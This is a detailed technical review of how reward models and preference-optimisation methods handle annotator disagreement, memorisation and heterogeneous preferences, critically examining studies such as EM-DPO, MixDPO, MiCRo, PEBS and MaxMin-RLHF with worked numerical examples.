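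Replacing people with AI judges doesn't avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave the same kinds of pairs to a language model with a standard judging prompt. The model picked a winner in 74% of disputed MultiPref pairs and 73% of undisputed ones. When one response complied with a disputed request and the other refused, it preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A developer who trains on these judgments gets clear labels for pairs that people disagreed about.

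Later tests suggest that more accurate reward models still perform poorly when annotators disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares models' scores with human scores on 500 items. For INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a large reward model, the correlation was 0.25 on the full set and 0.11 on the 65% of items with the most disagreement. Some of this drop is expected, because average human scores probably vary less on disputed items, which tends to lower the correlation. According to *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), the best reward models now agree with 94% of the choices in the RewardBench test and 84% in its successor, yet accurate models can still give clearly different scores to equally good responses. Benchmarks of this kind usually treat one response as better, so they don't penalise this error.

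### What reward models memorise

An unpenalised fit can learn labels one by one, and so satisfy even those that no general rule explains. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured how much this happens on two datasets that record who gave each label. In PRISM, 1,396 people in 38 countries talked to 21 language models and scored the responses from 1 to 100. In Community Alignment, people chose the best of four responses from one model, and the researchers used the English conversations of about 770 people in India and the United States. PRISM contains 57,900 pairs and Community Alignment contains 137,000.

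For each dataset, they trained a reward model on each of 25 subsets. Each person's pairs were in 20 of the subsets. They measured counterfactual memorisation, which is the average probability that models trained on a pair give its label, minus the average probability that the other models give it. If these averages are 0.9 and 0.4, the pair scores 0.5.

After training, the models ranked most of their training pairs correctly, and Verhoeven and colleagues describe most pairs as memorised. But models that had never trained on those pairs usually ranked them correctly too, so few pairs had a high counterfactual score. Many of these had short preferred responses, sometimes a single word, which went against the models' general rule that longer is better. The models also had to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal or a response in a language other than English.

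The strength of a person's preference was one of the best predictors of what a model retained. In PRISM, models gave a label more probability after training on it when the gap between the person's two scores was wider. On unseen pairs, the gap made almost no difference except at the extremes. Pairs on controversial political topics, where the preferred response depends on the person's own position, tended to fall in the middle on both measures. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since a good reward model would predict the easy cases from general rules and memorise only the difficult ones.

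Part of the pattern may come from the set-up. For PRISM, the researchers included each person's preference gap in the loss, so the models received direct information about which preferences were strong. Community Alignment has no such scores, so they estimated the gap from how much different people agreed about the same responses. On a pair split 70/30, even the best fit gives the labels an average probability of only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, so a model that maximises the likelihood will remember such pairs poorly, whatever its capacity.

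That limit doesn't apply to most PRISM pairs, because people wrote their own prompts and few pairs have a second person's label to contradict the first. Based on the exact cases, a long enough fit should satisfy nearly all of these labels, and the longest runs are consistent with this. Verhoeven and colleagues continued five of them for ten passes and infer from the training loss that the models had memorised every pair by then. The models took longer to memorise the contested pairs, which is compatible with Sasaki and Sato's finding that difficult pairs dominate the later updates in DPO.

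As in the politeness example, a model can memorise a group's labels without learning what the group wants. In Community Alignment, models predicted labels from people with at most a secondary education much worse when those particular people were absent from training. This happened even though each training subset contained four fifths of all users, and so normally included many other members of the group. The result may reflect something other than education, because nearly all the group's members came from a second round of recruitment. The researchers found no difference in topics or English proficiency that would explain it.

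The features in the analysis explained between a third and two fifths of the variation in counterfactual memorisation. Each pair had only five held-out models, so individual estimates are noisy. The reward models had only one billion parameters, although a reduced rerun with three-billion-parameter models gave closely correlated results.

### The second pass

These reward models were most accurate on new pairs after one pass over the data. By the third pass, their accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass, as one would expect if the models had memorised pairs during the previous pass.

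*Command A* (2025), a technical report by the company Cohere on its language model of that name, describes a much worse outcome. Its reward models' performance collapsed on a second pass through the training data, which Cohere attributes to memorisation. The team trained in two stages instead. The second stage used about 350,000 higher-quality examples and a peak learning rate of 0.000003, less than a tenth of the first stage's. The target probability was 0.999 for the most reliable labels and 0.5 for reliable ties. Like label smoothing, a target of 0.999 keeps the loss-minimising margin finite, at 6.9.

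It is unclear why one team saw a collapse and the other a loss of two or three points. Verhoeven and colleagues used LoRA to train only about 2% of the weights, and they cite several earlier studies in which models trained this way memorised less than models trained in full. The teams also used different data and learning rates. The projects listed in *RewardBench 2* show that a second pass isn't always harmful.

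In both cases, stopping early acted like a penalty, with the model fitting the training labels less closely but predicting new ones better. A model that stops after one pass has learned the rules that fit most labels but has had little time to memorise exceptions. Stopping early is therefore likely to reduce the fit more for people who prefer short answers or refusals than for people whose preferences match the common rules. Verhoeven and colleagues measured memorisation only after three passes, so their results don't test this directly.

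### Whether people agree with themselves

Some of the labels that models memorise may not reflect lasting preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling (2026)*, a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% in the 46 comparisons where the first preference had been strong and 59% in the 29 where it had been slight, but with so few comparisons that difference could easily be chance.

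A person who picks their favourite of two options 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will make the same choice on two occasions 68% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical tastes and the same reliability would also agree with each other 68% of the time. That lies between the agreement rates for Anthropic's annotators (63%) and OpenAI's (73%), though the tasks were different and ten people are a small sample.

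*Position* reports that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, on 56.4% of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. The researchers matched pairs by the similarity of the prompts, so an annotator who properly scores a good and a bad answer to the same question 40 points apart also counts as inconsistent. The figure is therefore not the share of judgements that people reverse. Of the 136 pairs flagged as inconsistent in the main analysis, only 65 had identical responses. The inconsistency rate also differs between counts, from 20% (136 of 683 pairs) in the main table to 55% (24,138 of 43,933) in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold.

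The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in which one person scored the same response from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases involved content on which nobody would have a real preference. Another 14 looked like preferences people had formed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers examined only inconsistent cases, so these numbers don't measure how common inconsistency is.

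Unstable scores also do less damage to preference pairs than to ratings. PRISM's pairs compare responses to the same prompt in the same turn. If someone scores two greetings at 10 and 5 one day and at 100 and 95 another, the scores are inconsistent but the label is the same.

Wording can change judgements too. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. In 17% of 281 comparisons, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

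### Noise, unstable preferences and different groups

Noise alone could produce about as much disagreement as there is in MultiPref. If four annotators all prefer the same response in each pair, but each picks it only 80% of the time, at least one will dissent on 59% of pairs. If each picks it 90% of the time, at least one will dissent on about a third. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were disputed. The comparison is rough, because MultiPref allowed ties and its disputed pairs exclude those where every preference was slight.

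Zhang and colleagues argue that the disagreements aren't simple noise because they have recognisable causes. But the same causes would appear if every annotator had mixed feelings about length, since people are also more likely to waver when a long answer and a short one each have advantages. A better test would be whether the same annotators consistently choose the shorter response. MultiPref's annotators labelled 225 pairs each on average, which should be enough to check.

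*Position* proposes unstable preferences as a third possibility besides carelessness and real differences. It argues that giving each annotator a choice sharpness κ, or using a richer noise model, does not already cover this possibility, because making errors around a fixed preference is different from having no preference, and because the errors found were not symmetrical. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did, and removing the less consistent half changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

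That result depends on the measure of inconsistency, which compares the variation in a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, with the variation across random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who separates mild requests from serious ones within a theme will therefore look inconsistent, while someone who rates the whole theme as very harmful will look reliable. The second person will also tend to have higher ratings, so some of the correlation may come from the measure itself. The reworded prompts are better evidence of instability because the request stays the same.

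Inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which the researchers cite against the simpler explanation that reversals come from inattention. They also found that age, education, politics and psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so a developer couldn't remove the inconsistency by excluding one type of person. They accept that a preference formed on the spot still carries some information, since someone who chooses a response in three quarters of contexts has a weak preference for it, and that training on that preference can be reasonable.

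Some evidence suggests that annotators form lasting groups, but it is weak. Wang and colleagues found that 24% of the responses they examined in HelpSteer2 had both low and high helpfulness ratings, which looks more like two opposing groups than small differences around an average. But each response had only three to five ratings, so a single careless one can produce the same pattern. The education result in Community Alignment involves an identifiable set of people, but the effect of their education can't be separated from the effect of how they were recruited.

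Some apparent disputes may not involve conflict. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, instead of asking which was best. One example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For 79% of 107 prompts, at least two of the responses were each acceptable to a majority of the three people who judged them.

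Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence of several valid cultural perspectives. The figure alone doesn't show that, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same test. But the study does show that a forced choice can hide the fact that some people would be content with either response. They must still pick one, and their picks may appear in the data as disagreement, even though they would lose little if a model satisfied only one side.

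### What the labels cannot settle

One comparison would separate stable differences from everything that varies within a person. Let R be the rate at which people agree with their own earlier choice on a pair, and A the rate at which two different people agree on it. If choices are independent, then

R − A = 2 × the variance, across people, of the probability of choosing the first response.

If all annotators have the same preferences and reliability, the rate at which an annotator repeats their own choice (R) equals the rate at which two randomly chosen annotators agree (A). If they instead form two equal-sized groups with opposite preferences, and each annotator picks their favourite 80% of the time, R is 68% and A is 50%. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 provide A but not R. The three-day retest provides R, but for ten people on a different task.

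Even with both figures, a developer would not know why people disagree. In PRISM and most of Community Alignment, people wrote their own prompts, so a difference between two groups' labels may come from what they asked rather than what they like. Researchers could separate the two by giving the same prompts to randomly chosen members of each group. Repeated labels could also make a consistent error, such as misreading an instruction the same way every time, look like a stable preference.

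These measurements also don't show whose preferences a model stops satisfying when a penalty is added. Researchers would need to train the same model on the same labels with different penalties and stopping points, and record whose preferences it no longer satisfied. PRISM and Community Alignment identify their annotators, so the experiment is possible with existing data. A per-annotator correction could preserve stable dissenting labels, but it would also preserve accidental ones.

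## Trials of methods that model or protect groups

A pooled fit uses only the share of labels favouring each option in a pair. Some methods that try to serve several groups work with the same anonymous labels, but most need more information, such as a description of what the user wants, a few labels from each user, or a record of which labels came from the same annotator.

### Mixtures fitted to anonymous labels

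A mixture model assumes that annotators belong to K groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry model. If group k makes up a share wₖ of the annotators and gives responses the scores rₖ, then

P(a preferred to b) = w₁σ(r₁(a) − r₁(b)) + … + w_K σ(r_K(a) − r_K(b)).

On a single pair, this extra flexibility doesn't improve the fit, because one shared score function can already match any split.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, fit mixtures with expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard algorithm for data with hidden groups. Their version, EM-DPO, works as follows:

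1. Make K copies of the reference model and give the groups equal shares.
2. For each annotator, use the group shares and how well each group's policy predicts the annotator's labels to calculate the probability of belonging to each group.
3. Set each group's share to the average of these probabilities.
4. Train each group's policy with DPO on everyone's labels, weighting each label by the probability that its annotator belongs to the group.
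5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose two groups are equally common, and one chooses polite responses 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. An annotator who chooses the polite response once has a 90% probability of belonging to the first group, and one who chooses it three times out of three has a 99.9% probability. EM can therefore sort people well if it has several labels from each person and a record of who gave each label.

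If each person makes only one comparison, even unlimited data may not reveal how people's preferences differ. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this for utilities that are weighted sums of features. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, every comparison splits 50 to 50, as it would if everyone were indifferent.

Asking people to choose the best of three responses can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose half the population gives short, medium and long answers utilities of −2, 0 and 2, and the other half reverses them. Under the natural extension of the Bradley–Terry model to three options, people choose the medium answer 12% of the time and each of the others 44% of the time. Indifferent people would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a 2012 econometrics theorem showing that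 such choices identify the whole distribution of the weights people give to features of the responses. The theorem requires that the features vary enough in every direction and that the options people see don't depend on their tastes.

The paper's abstract extends the negative result to any finite number of comparisons per person, but the proof covers only one comparison each. Two can help, because people in opposed groups repeat their own choices more often than indifferent people do.

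To test the theory, the researchers simulated people who each made one choice between phrases describing a personality. Two personalities had exactly opposite tastes. The table shows accuracy on each personality's preferences.

| Method | Personality 1 (30% of people) | Personality 2 (30%) | Personality 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
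| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO with true group labels | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Average accuracy, weighted by group size, was 58.0% for both ordinary DPO and EM-DPO with two-way choices. Three-way choices raised EM-DPO's average to 60.4%, still far below the 74.4% achieved with true group labels. Some of that gain may come from more data, since the winner of a three-way choice beats two alternatives instead of one. The researchers also used whichever learned policy suited each personality best, but a developer would need some other way to match people to policies.

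*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) uses anonymous labels to model differences in how strongly people hold preferences, but does not identify groups. In DPO, β also acts as the choice sharpness, and MixDPO replaces its fixed value with a distribution learned during training. The loss for a pair is −log of the average of σ(βh) over that distribution, where h is how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response.

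Because β is always positive, the model can represent strong and weak preferences for the same response, but not opposite preferences. It can also reduce the influence of labels that disagree with the policy. If β is 0.02 or 0.18 with equal probability, instead of always 0.1, a label that the policy strongly contradicts (h = −20) pulls on h only a quarter as strongly as in ordinary DPO. This protects training from mistaken labels, but also weakens labels from a consistent minority.

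The evidence for MixDPO includes labels from real people. Imai and colleagues report an 11.2-point gain in aggregate performance with the language model Pythia-2.8B. On PRISM, average margins across groups defined by age, gender, education and employment were also larger than under DPO, although this doesn't necessarily mean that the policy satisfies more preferences.

### Routing by context

If a developer knows something about the situation, the mixture's weights can depend on it. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a router, a small network that takes the prompt as input and assigns a weight to each of K reward functions. The reward functions are separate final layers, called heads, on one frozen reward model, so adding another takes little extra computation. Training explicitly regularises the fit with a bonus for spreading the weights evenly, which stops one head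 from dominating.

Shen and colleagues justify the mixture with a theorem that a single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error when groups differ. A single model can match how annotators split on any one pair, so at least part of that error must be measured against a model that receives the annotator's group as an input.

In a second stage of training, the router also receives a description of what the user wants. It learns from about 50 labelled examples for each criterion, such as clarity or humour. For each example, the algorithm increases the weight of the heads that predicted the label well. In the algorithm's simplest setting, if two equally weighted heads assigned probabilities of 80% and 20% to the observed label, their new weights would be 0.8 and 0.2. The router then learns to reproduce these weights from the prompt and description.

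The table shows average accuracy on HelpSteer2 and on RPR, a dataset in which each pair comes with a stated criterion. Preference-700K is a much larger collection of ordinary preference pairs.

| Training data | Test data | One reward function | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
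| Preference-700K | RPR | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

The largest gain, 16 points, came from training data with unusually strong conflict. Shen and colleagues built separate preference pairs from the ratings on each criterion, then removed the pairs on which all criteria agreed. With Preference-700K, the gain was about one point. Some of the improvement may come from extra examples that stated the criterion, which MiCRo had and the single reward function did not.

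The groups in these tests are criteria, not people, and some of the descriptions are synthetic. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real users often don't state their intent. They also warn that a head may learn harmful preferences, and suggest testing each head on safety data and switching off any that fail.

### Adapting to a person from a few labels

Variational preference learning, the method that Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, infers what a user wants from some of that user's earlier comparisons. One network, the encoder, turns the comparisons into a distribution over a short list of numbers z. The reward model then scores each response using both the text and z. Training maximises

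average log-likelihood of the user's labels − strength × KL(encoder's distribution ‖ common starting distribution).

The penalty in this formula keeps each user's distribution close to a shared one. If it is too strong, everyone gets nearly the same distribution and the method behaves like a pooled model, while a penalty that is too weak can let the encoder overfit a handful of labels. In Poddar and colleagues' tests, the method predicted choices far better than a pooled model, but the users were simulated and followed consistent rules.

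In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) aim to adapt to people whose tastes differ from those of everyone in the training data. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, receives several labelled comparisons from a new person and predicts that person's next choice without retraining. In the version they analyse mathematically, the predicted margin is a fixed linear function of the average of label (+1 or −1) × feature difference.

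They prove that this can fail even with unlimited labels, because the average label isn't proportional to the strength of the preference. If the feature difference is always 1, a preference weight of 1 gives an average label of 0.46, and a weight of 4 gives 0.96. A linear rule that recovers the first weight correctly would estimate the second as 2.1. With several features, these distortions can also change which response the model ranks first.

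Sun and colleagues' theorem about adaptation from binary labels covers only a single layer of a simplified transformer, though they describe such adaptation as fundamentally impossible even with expressive transformers. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied comparisons from one person determine that person's weights, because the logistic function is invertible. The obstacle is therefore the fixed linear rule rather than a lack of information in the labels.

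The proposed remedy is to record how long people take to choose, since they usually decide faster when their preference is stronger. In a standard model of decision-making, the average label divided by the average response time equals twice the difference in utility. A linear rule can then recover the weights. The theory assumes that several people with identical preferences label every comparison, so that the averages are accurate.

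In simulations with GPT-2, using response times raised accuracy on an unfamiliar type of person from 69.4% to 87.5%, but lowered it on familiar types from 92.5% to 90.5%. In a test on 42 real people who chose between pairs of foods, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 earlier choices from each new group. It is unclear whether this would work for language-model responses, because the time someone takes to compare long texts depends heavily on how long they take to read them.

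### Clustering annotators

When a dataset identifies its annotators, a developer can group those who make similar choices. The evidence so far suggests that this works well when researchers have built clear groups into the data, but it has brought little benefit with real annotators.

Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each answering 32 survey questions in line with polling results from their country. EM-DPO was 2.9 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain and 1.3 points more accurate for Pakistan, but 1.7 points less accurate for Indonesia and 0.7 points less accurate for Mexico. Its margins were larger for all four countries, so its predictions were more confident but not consistently more accurate. Training separate models with the true country labels was not consistently better either, so the four groups'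 preferences may have conflicted little.

In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) tried clustering on real labels from 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers learned a list of numbers describing each person's preferences, used these lists to divide the people into two groups, and trained a reward model for each group. The separate models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model. All three are close to chance, so the pooled model had learned very little that clustering could improve. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

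*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, August 2026) reported much larger gains. Clustering raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and reduced the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. However, all 60 raters were simulated, in three groups that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. The groups mostly preferred different lengths, and the clustering algorithm received response length as an explicit feature.

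Gopinadh and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that majorities dominate pooled training, and they label one group the majority and two the minorities. But each group had 20 raters, so the pooled model's uneven accuracy must have some other cause, such as the reward model's features or the particular prompts. The experiment shows that separating conflicting rules can help, but it doesn't test what happens to a small group.

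Clustering also has practical drawbacks. Each cluster needs its own reward model or policy, which learns from less data than a pooled model would. The developer has to choose the number of groups, and EM can converge to a poor solution if it is badly initialised. A new user must label some examples before the developer can assign them to a cluster. Chidambaram and colleagues accept that real preferences probably lie on a continuum, in which case any boundary between groups is partly arbitrary.

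### Shrinkage from one model per person to one for everyone

Shrinkage avoids fixed groups by giving each person a separate estimate and penalising its distance from the pooled one. Suppose a person has given n ratings and we want to estimate b, that person's typical rating. We can choose b to minimise

sum of (rating − b)² + λ(b − pooled average)².

The best value is

b = (n × personal average + λ × pooled average) / (n + λ).

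At λ = 0, each person's estimate is independent of everyone else's. As λ grows, all the estimates approach the pooled average. For example, if the pooled average is 60 and a person's own ratings average 80, that person's estimate is 80 at λ = 0 and moves towards 60 as λ grows.

| Penalty λ | After 1 rating | After 4 ratings | After 16 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 64 | 70 | 76 |
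| 36 | 60.5 | 62 | 66.2 |
| Unlimited | 60 | 60 | 60 |

An empirical-Bayes method estimates λ from the data by dividing the variance of each person's ratings around their own average by the variance of those averages across people. If the standard deviations are 20 and 10, λ = 400/100 = 4. When people differ greatly from one another but each rates consistently, λ is small and each person's estimate depends more on their own ratings.

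The same penalty can override a dissenting preference. Suppose the pooled model gives politeness a weight of 1, while one person's own labels imply a weight of −1. If each label counts like a rating in the formula, the combined weight is (λ − n)/(λ + n). With λ = 4, the model would start to favour blunt responses for this person only at the fifth label. The penalty limits the effect of a single mistaken click, but it also slows learning about people with unusual tastes.

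*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies shrinkage to real ratings from PRISM. It starts with a pooled reward model, which it leaves unchanged. For each person, it fits a straight line that converts the model's score into that person's rating from 0 to 100, then shrinks the line's slope and offset towards the population's values.

Across 1,394 people, the typical error in predicting new ratings was 25.5 points with one shared line, 23.7 with separate lines and 23.3 with shrinkage, which was 8.6% lower than with the shared line. When Raj trained on each person's earlier ratings and tested on later ones, the improvement was still 7.6%. Demographic groups could not replace the individual estimates. Of six demographic characteristics, only gender had a detectable effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in the measure it affected.

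The correction did not help the model rank responses. Accuracy on preference pairs was 68.3% with or without it, because applying the same line with a positive slope to both scores keeps them in the same order. Most of the reduction in error came from the offsets, which cancel out when one person compares two responses. PEBS therefore mainly corrects for how people use the rating scale, not for what they prefer. The slopes can still improve the predicted probabilities, since they act similarly to choice sharpness.

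Raj also relabelled pairs with corrected scores and trained new DPO policies, and reports gains of 8.8 and 12.9 percentage points in a test on people who were absent from training. Shrinkage may not have caused these gains, since a positive slope can't change which of two responses scores higher for the same person.

The method did worse than the shared line with about three ratings per person, but better with five or more. Separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20 ratings per person to match the shared line. Shrinkage also increased the error for 28% of people, and it most affects those with the fewest ratings. Raj recommends checking its effect on minority annotators when unusual views matter. In another test, which grouped ratings by prompt instead of by person, the correction increased the error by 171% with a Llama-3-8B reward model.

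### One policy for the worst-off group

When everyone must receive the same policy, personalisation does not help, and a developer has to decide how to divide the losses between groups.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with what they call an impossibility result. They compare the policy trained on a pooled reward model with the policy that would be best for group u, and judge both by the group's own objective. Under their assumptions, the group's loss is at least

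C × ε × (1 − w),

where w is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its choices are. C depends on the features and grows as the KL penalty β gets smaller. The final factor is 0.8 for a group that makes up 20% of the population and 0.2 for one that makes up 80%. With two groups, the guaranteed loss is therefore four times as large for the minority.

The theorem is narrower than its name suggests. The argument assumes that one Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the average of the groups' choices, which Shirali and colleagues prove is sometimes false. The proof sketch also squares the difference between reward models, which would normally give a bound with ε²(1 − w)² instead of ε(1 − w). More importantly, if the groups' best policies differ, any single policy must fall short for at least one group, and max-min training can only change how that loss is shared among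 them.

MaxMin-RLHF first assigns each annotator entirely to the reward model that best predicts their labels and retrains each model on its own annotators, repeating until the groups settle. It then looks for the policy that maximises

the lowest average reward of any group − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At each step of policy training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy in that group's favour.

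In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. These two aims are compatible, so the test doesn't show what happens when one group can gain only if another loses.

The larger experiments used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with conflicting preferences. When the groups were equally large, a pooled reward model predicted their choices with 66.8% and 70.4% accuracy. When one group was ten times as large as the other, the model's accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority.

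Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies based on Tulu2-7B and had GPT-4 compare the policies' responses with the original model's. The table gives win rates for groups A and B, where B is the minority in the last column.

| Test | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
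| 3 | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

The middle column is the fairer comparison for MaxMin-RLHF, because the annotators whose preferences trained its reward models appear to have been evenly divided. Group B's win rate is 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points higher under MaxMin-RLHF than in that column, and 10 to 15 points higher than in the last column. It is encouraging that all three gains over the middle column are positive, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because, with only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points.

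### Group-robust losses and noisy groups

In 2024 Ramesh and colleagues proposed group-robust preference optimisation, which applies the worst-case idea directly to the preference loss. Training gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, so that the policy minimises the loss of the worst-fitted group. The method requires a group label for each annotator but no separate reward models.

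A single pair of responses shows how this differs from a pooled fit. If a share p of a group prefers response a, the group's average loss at margin m is log(1 + e^m) − pm. When most of one group prefers a and most of another prefers b, the larger of the two groups' losses is minimised at m = 0, whatever the groups' sizes. Even if one group included 99% of annotators and was unanimous, while the other split 55 to 45 the opposite way, the best margin would still be zero.

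A group that labels carelessly can therefore prevent a policy from learning anything about the pairs that group shares with others. If all its members choose at random, the group's loss is lowest at m = 0, and any positive margin increases the worst loss. One fix is to subtract the lowest loss each group could achieve and compare only the excess. If one group prefers a by 90 to 10 and the other chooses at random, this raises the best margin from 0 to 0.92, which corresponds to a predicted share of 72% for a.

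The same problem can affect max-min training with learned groups. EM may put careless annotators in their own cluster, and the worst-case rule protects that cluster as much as any other, however small it is.

### Whether labels can identify the worst-off group

Shirali and colleagues' argument for weighted sums of utilities is also a more basic objection to maximising the lowest reward. Preference labels don't determine the constant added to each group's utilities, and changing that constant can change which group appears worst off.

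| | Utility of a | Utility of b |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3 | 1 |
| Group B | 0 | 1 |
| Group B, with 5 added | 5 | 6 |

Adding 5 to group B's utilities doesn't change its labels. With the original utilities, the lowest utility is 0 for a and 1 for b, so max-min training without a KL penalty chooses b. With 5 added, the lowest utility is 3 for a and 1 for b, so it chooses a. Response a has the higher average utility in both cases. The theorem behind Shirali and colleagues' argument covers only rules that score each response by combining the groups' utilities for that response.

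The group that MaxMin-RLHF prioritises may depend on arbitrary offsets that training leaves in the fitted reward models, unless the developer sets a common zero point for them.

A defender of max-min can reply by comparing groups' regrets instead of their utilities. A group's regret is the utility it would get from its own best policy minus the utility it gets from the shared one, so adding a constant to all the group's utilities does not change its regret. The theorem does not cover regret, because regret also depends on the group's utility for other responses. Shirali and colleagues note that the theorem does not cover Borda count for the same reason.

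In the example, suppose the policy produces *a* with probability q. Group A's regret is 2(1 − q) and group B's is q. The larger regret is smallest at q = 2/3, whichever version of group B's utilities we use. This policy also maximises a weighted average of the groups' utilities, with a weight of 1/3 on group A and 2/3 on group B. The two sides are therefore closer than they appear, because both allow weighted averages. They differ in how they choose the weights. Under the max-min regret rule, the weights come from the conflict between the groups, whereas Shirali and colleagues prefer to weight people equally unless there is a strong reason not to. They accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

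Chidambaram and colleagues use this kind of regret to combine the policies from EM-DPO. On the simulated survey answers, the largest regret of any group was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for choosing evenly among the separate policies. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. The calculation treats each learned policy as the best one for its group, so mistakes in the clustering also distort the regrets.

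Comparing regret between groups still requires a common unit. If group B's labels became twice as consistent, its fitted utilities would double even if its members cared no more than before. The max-min regret policy would then produce a with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3. The average-utility rule has the same weakness, since it clearly chooses a with the original utilities but would be tied if group B's doubled.
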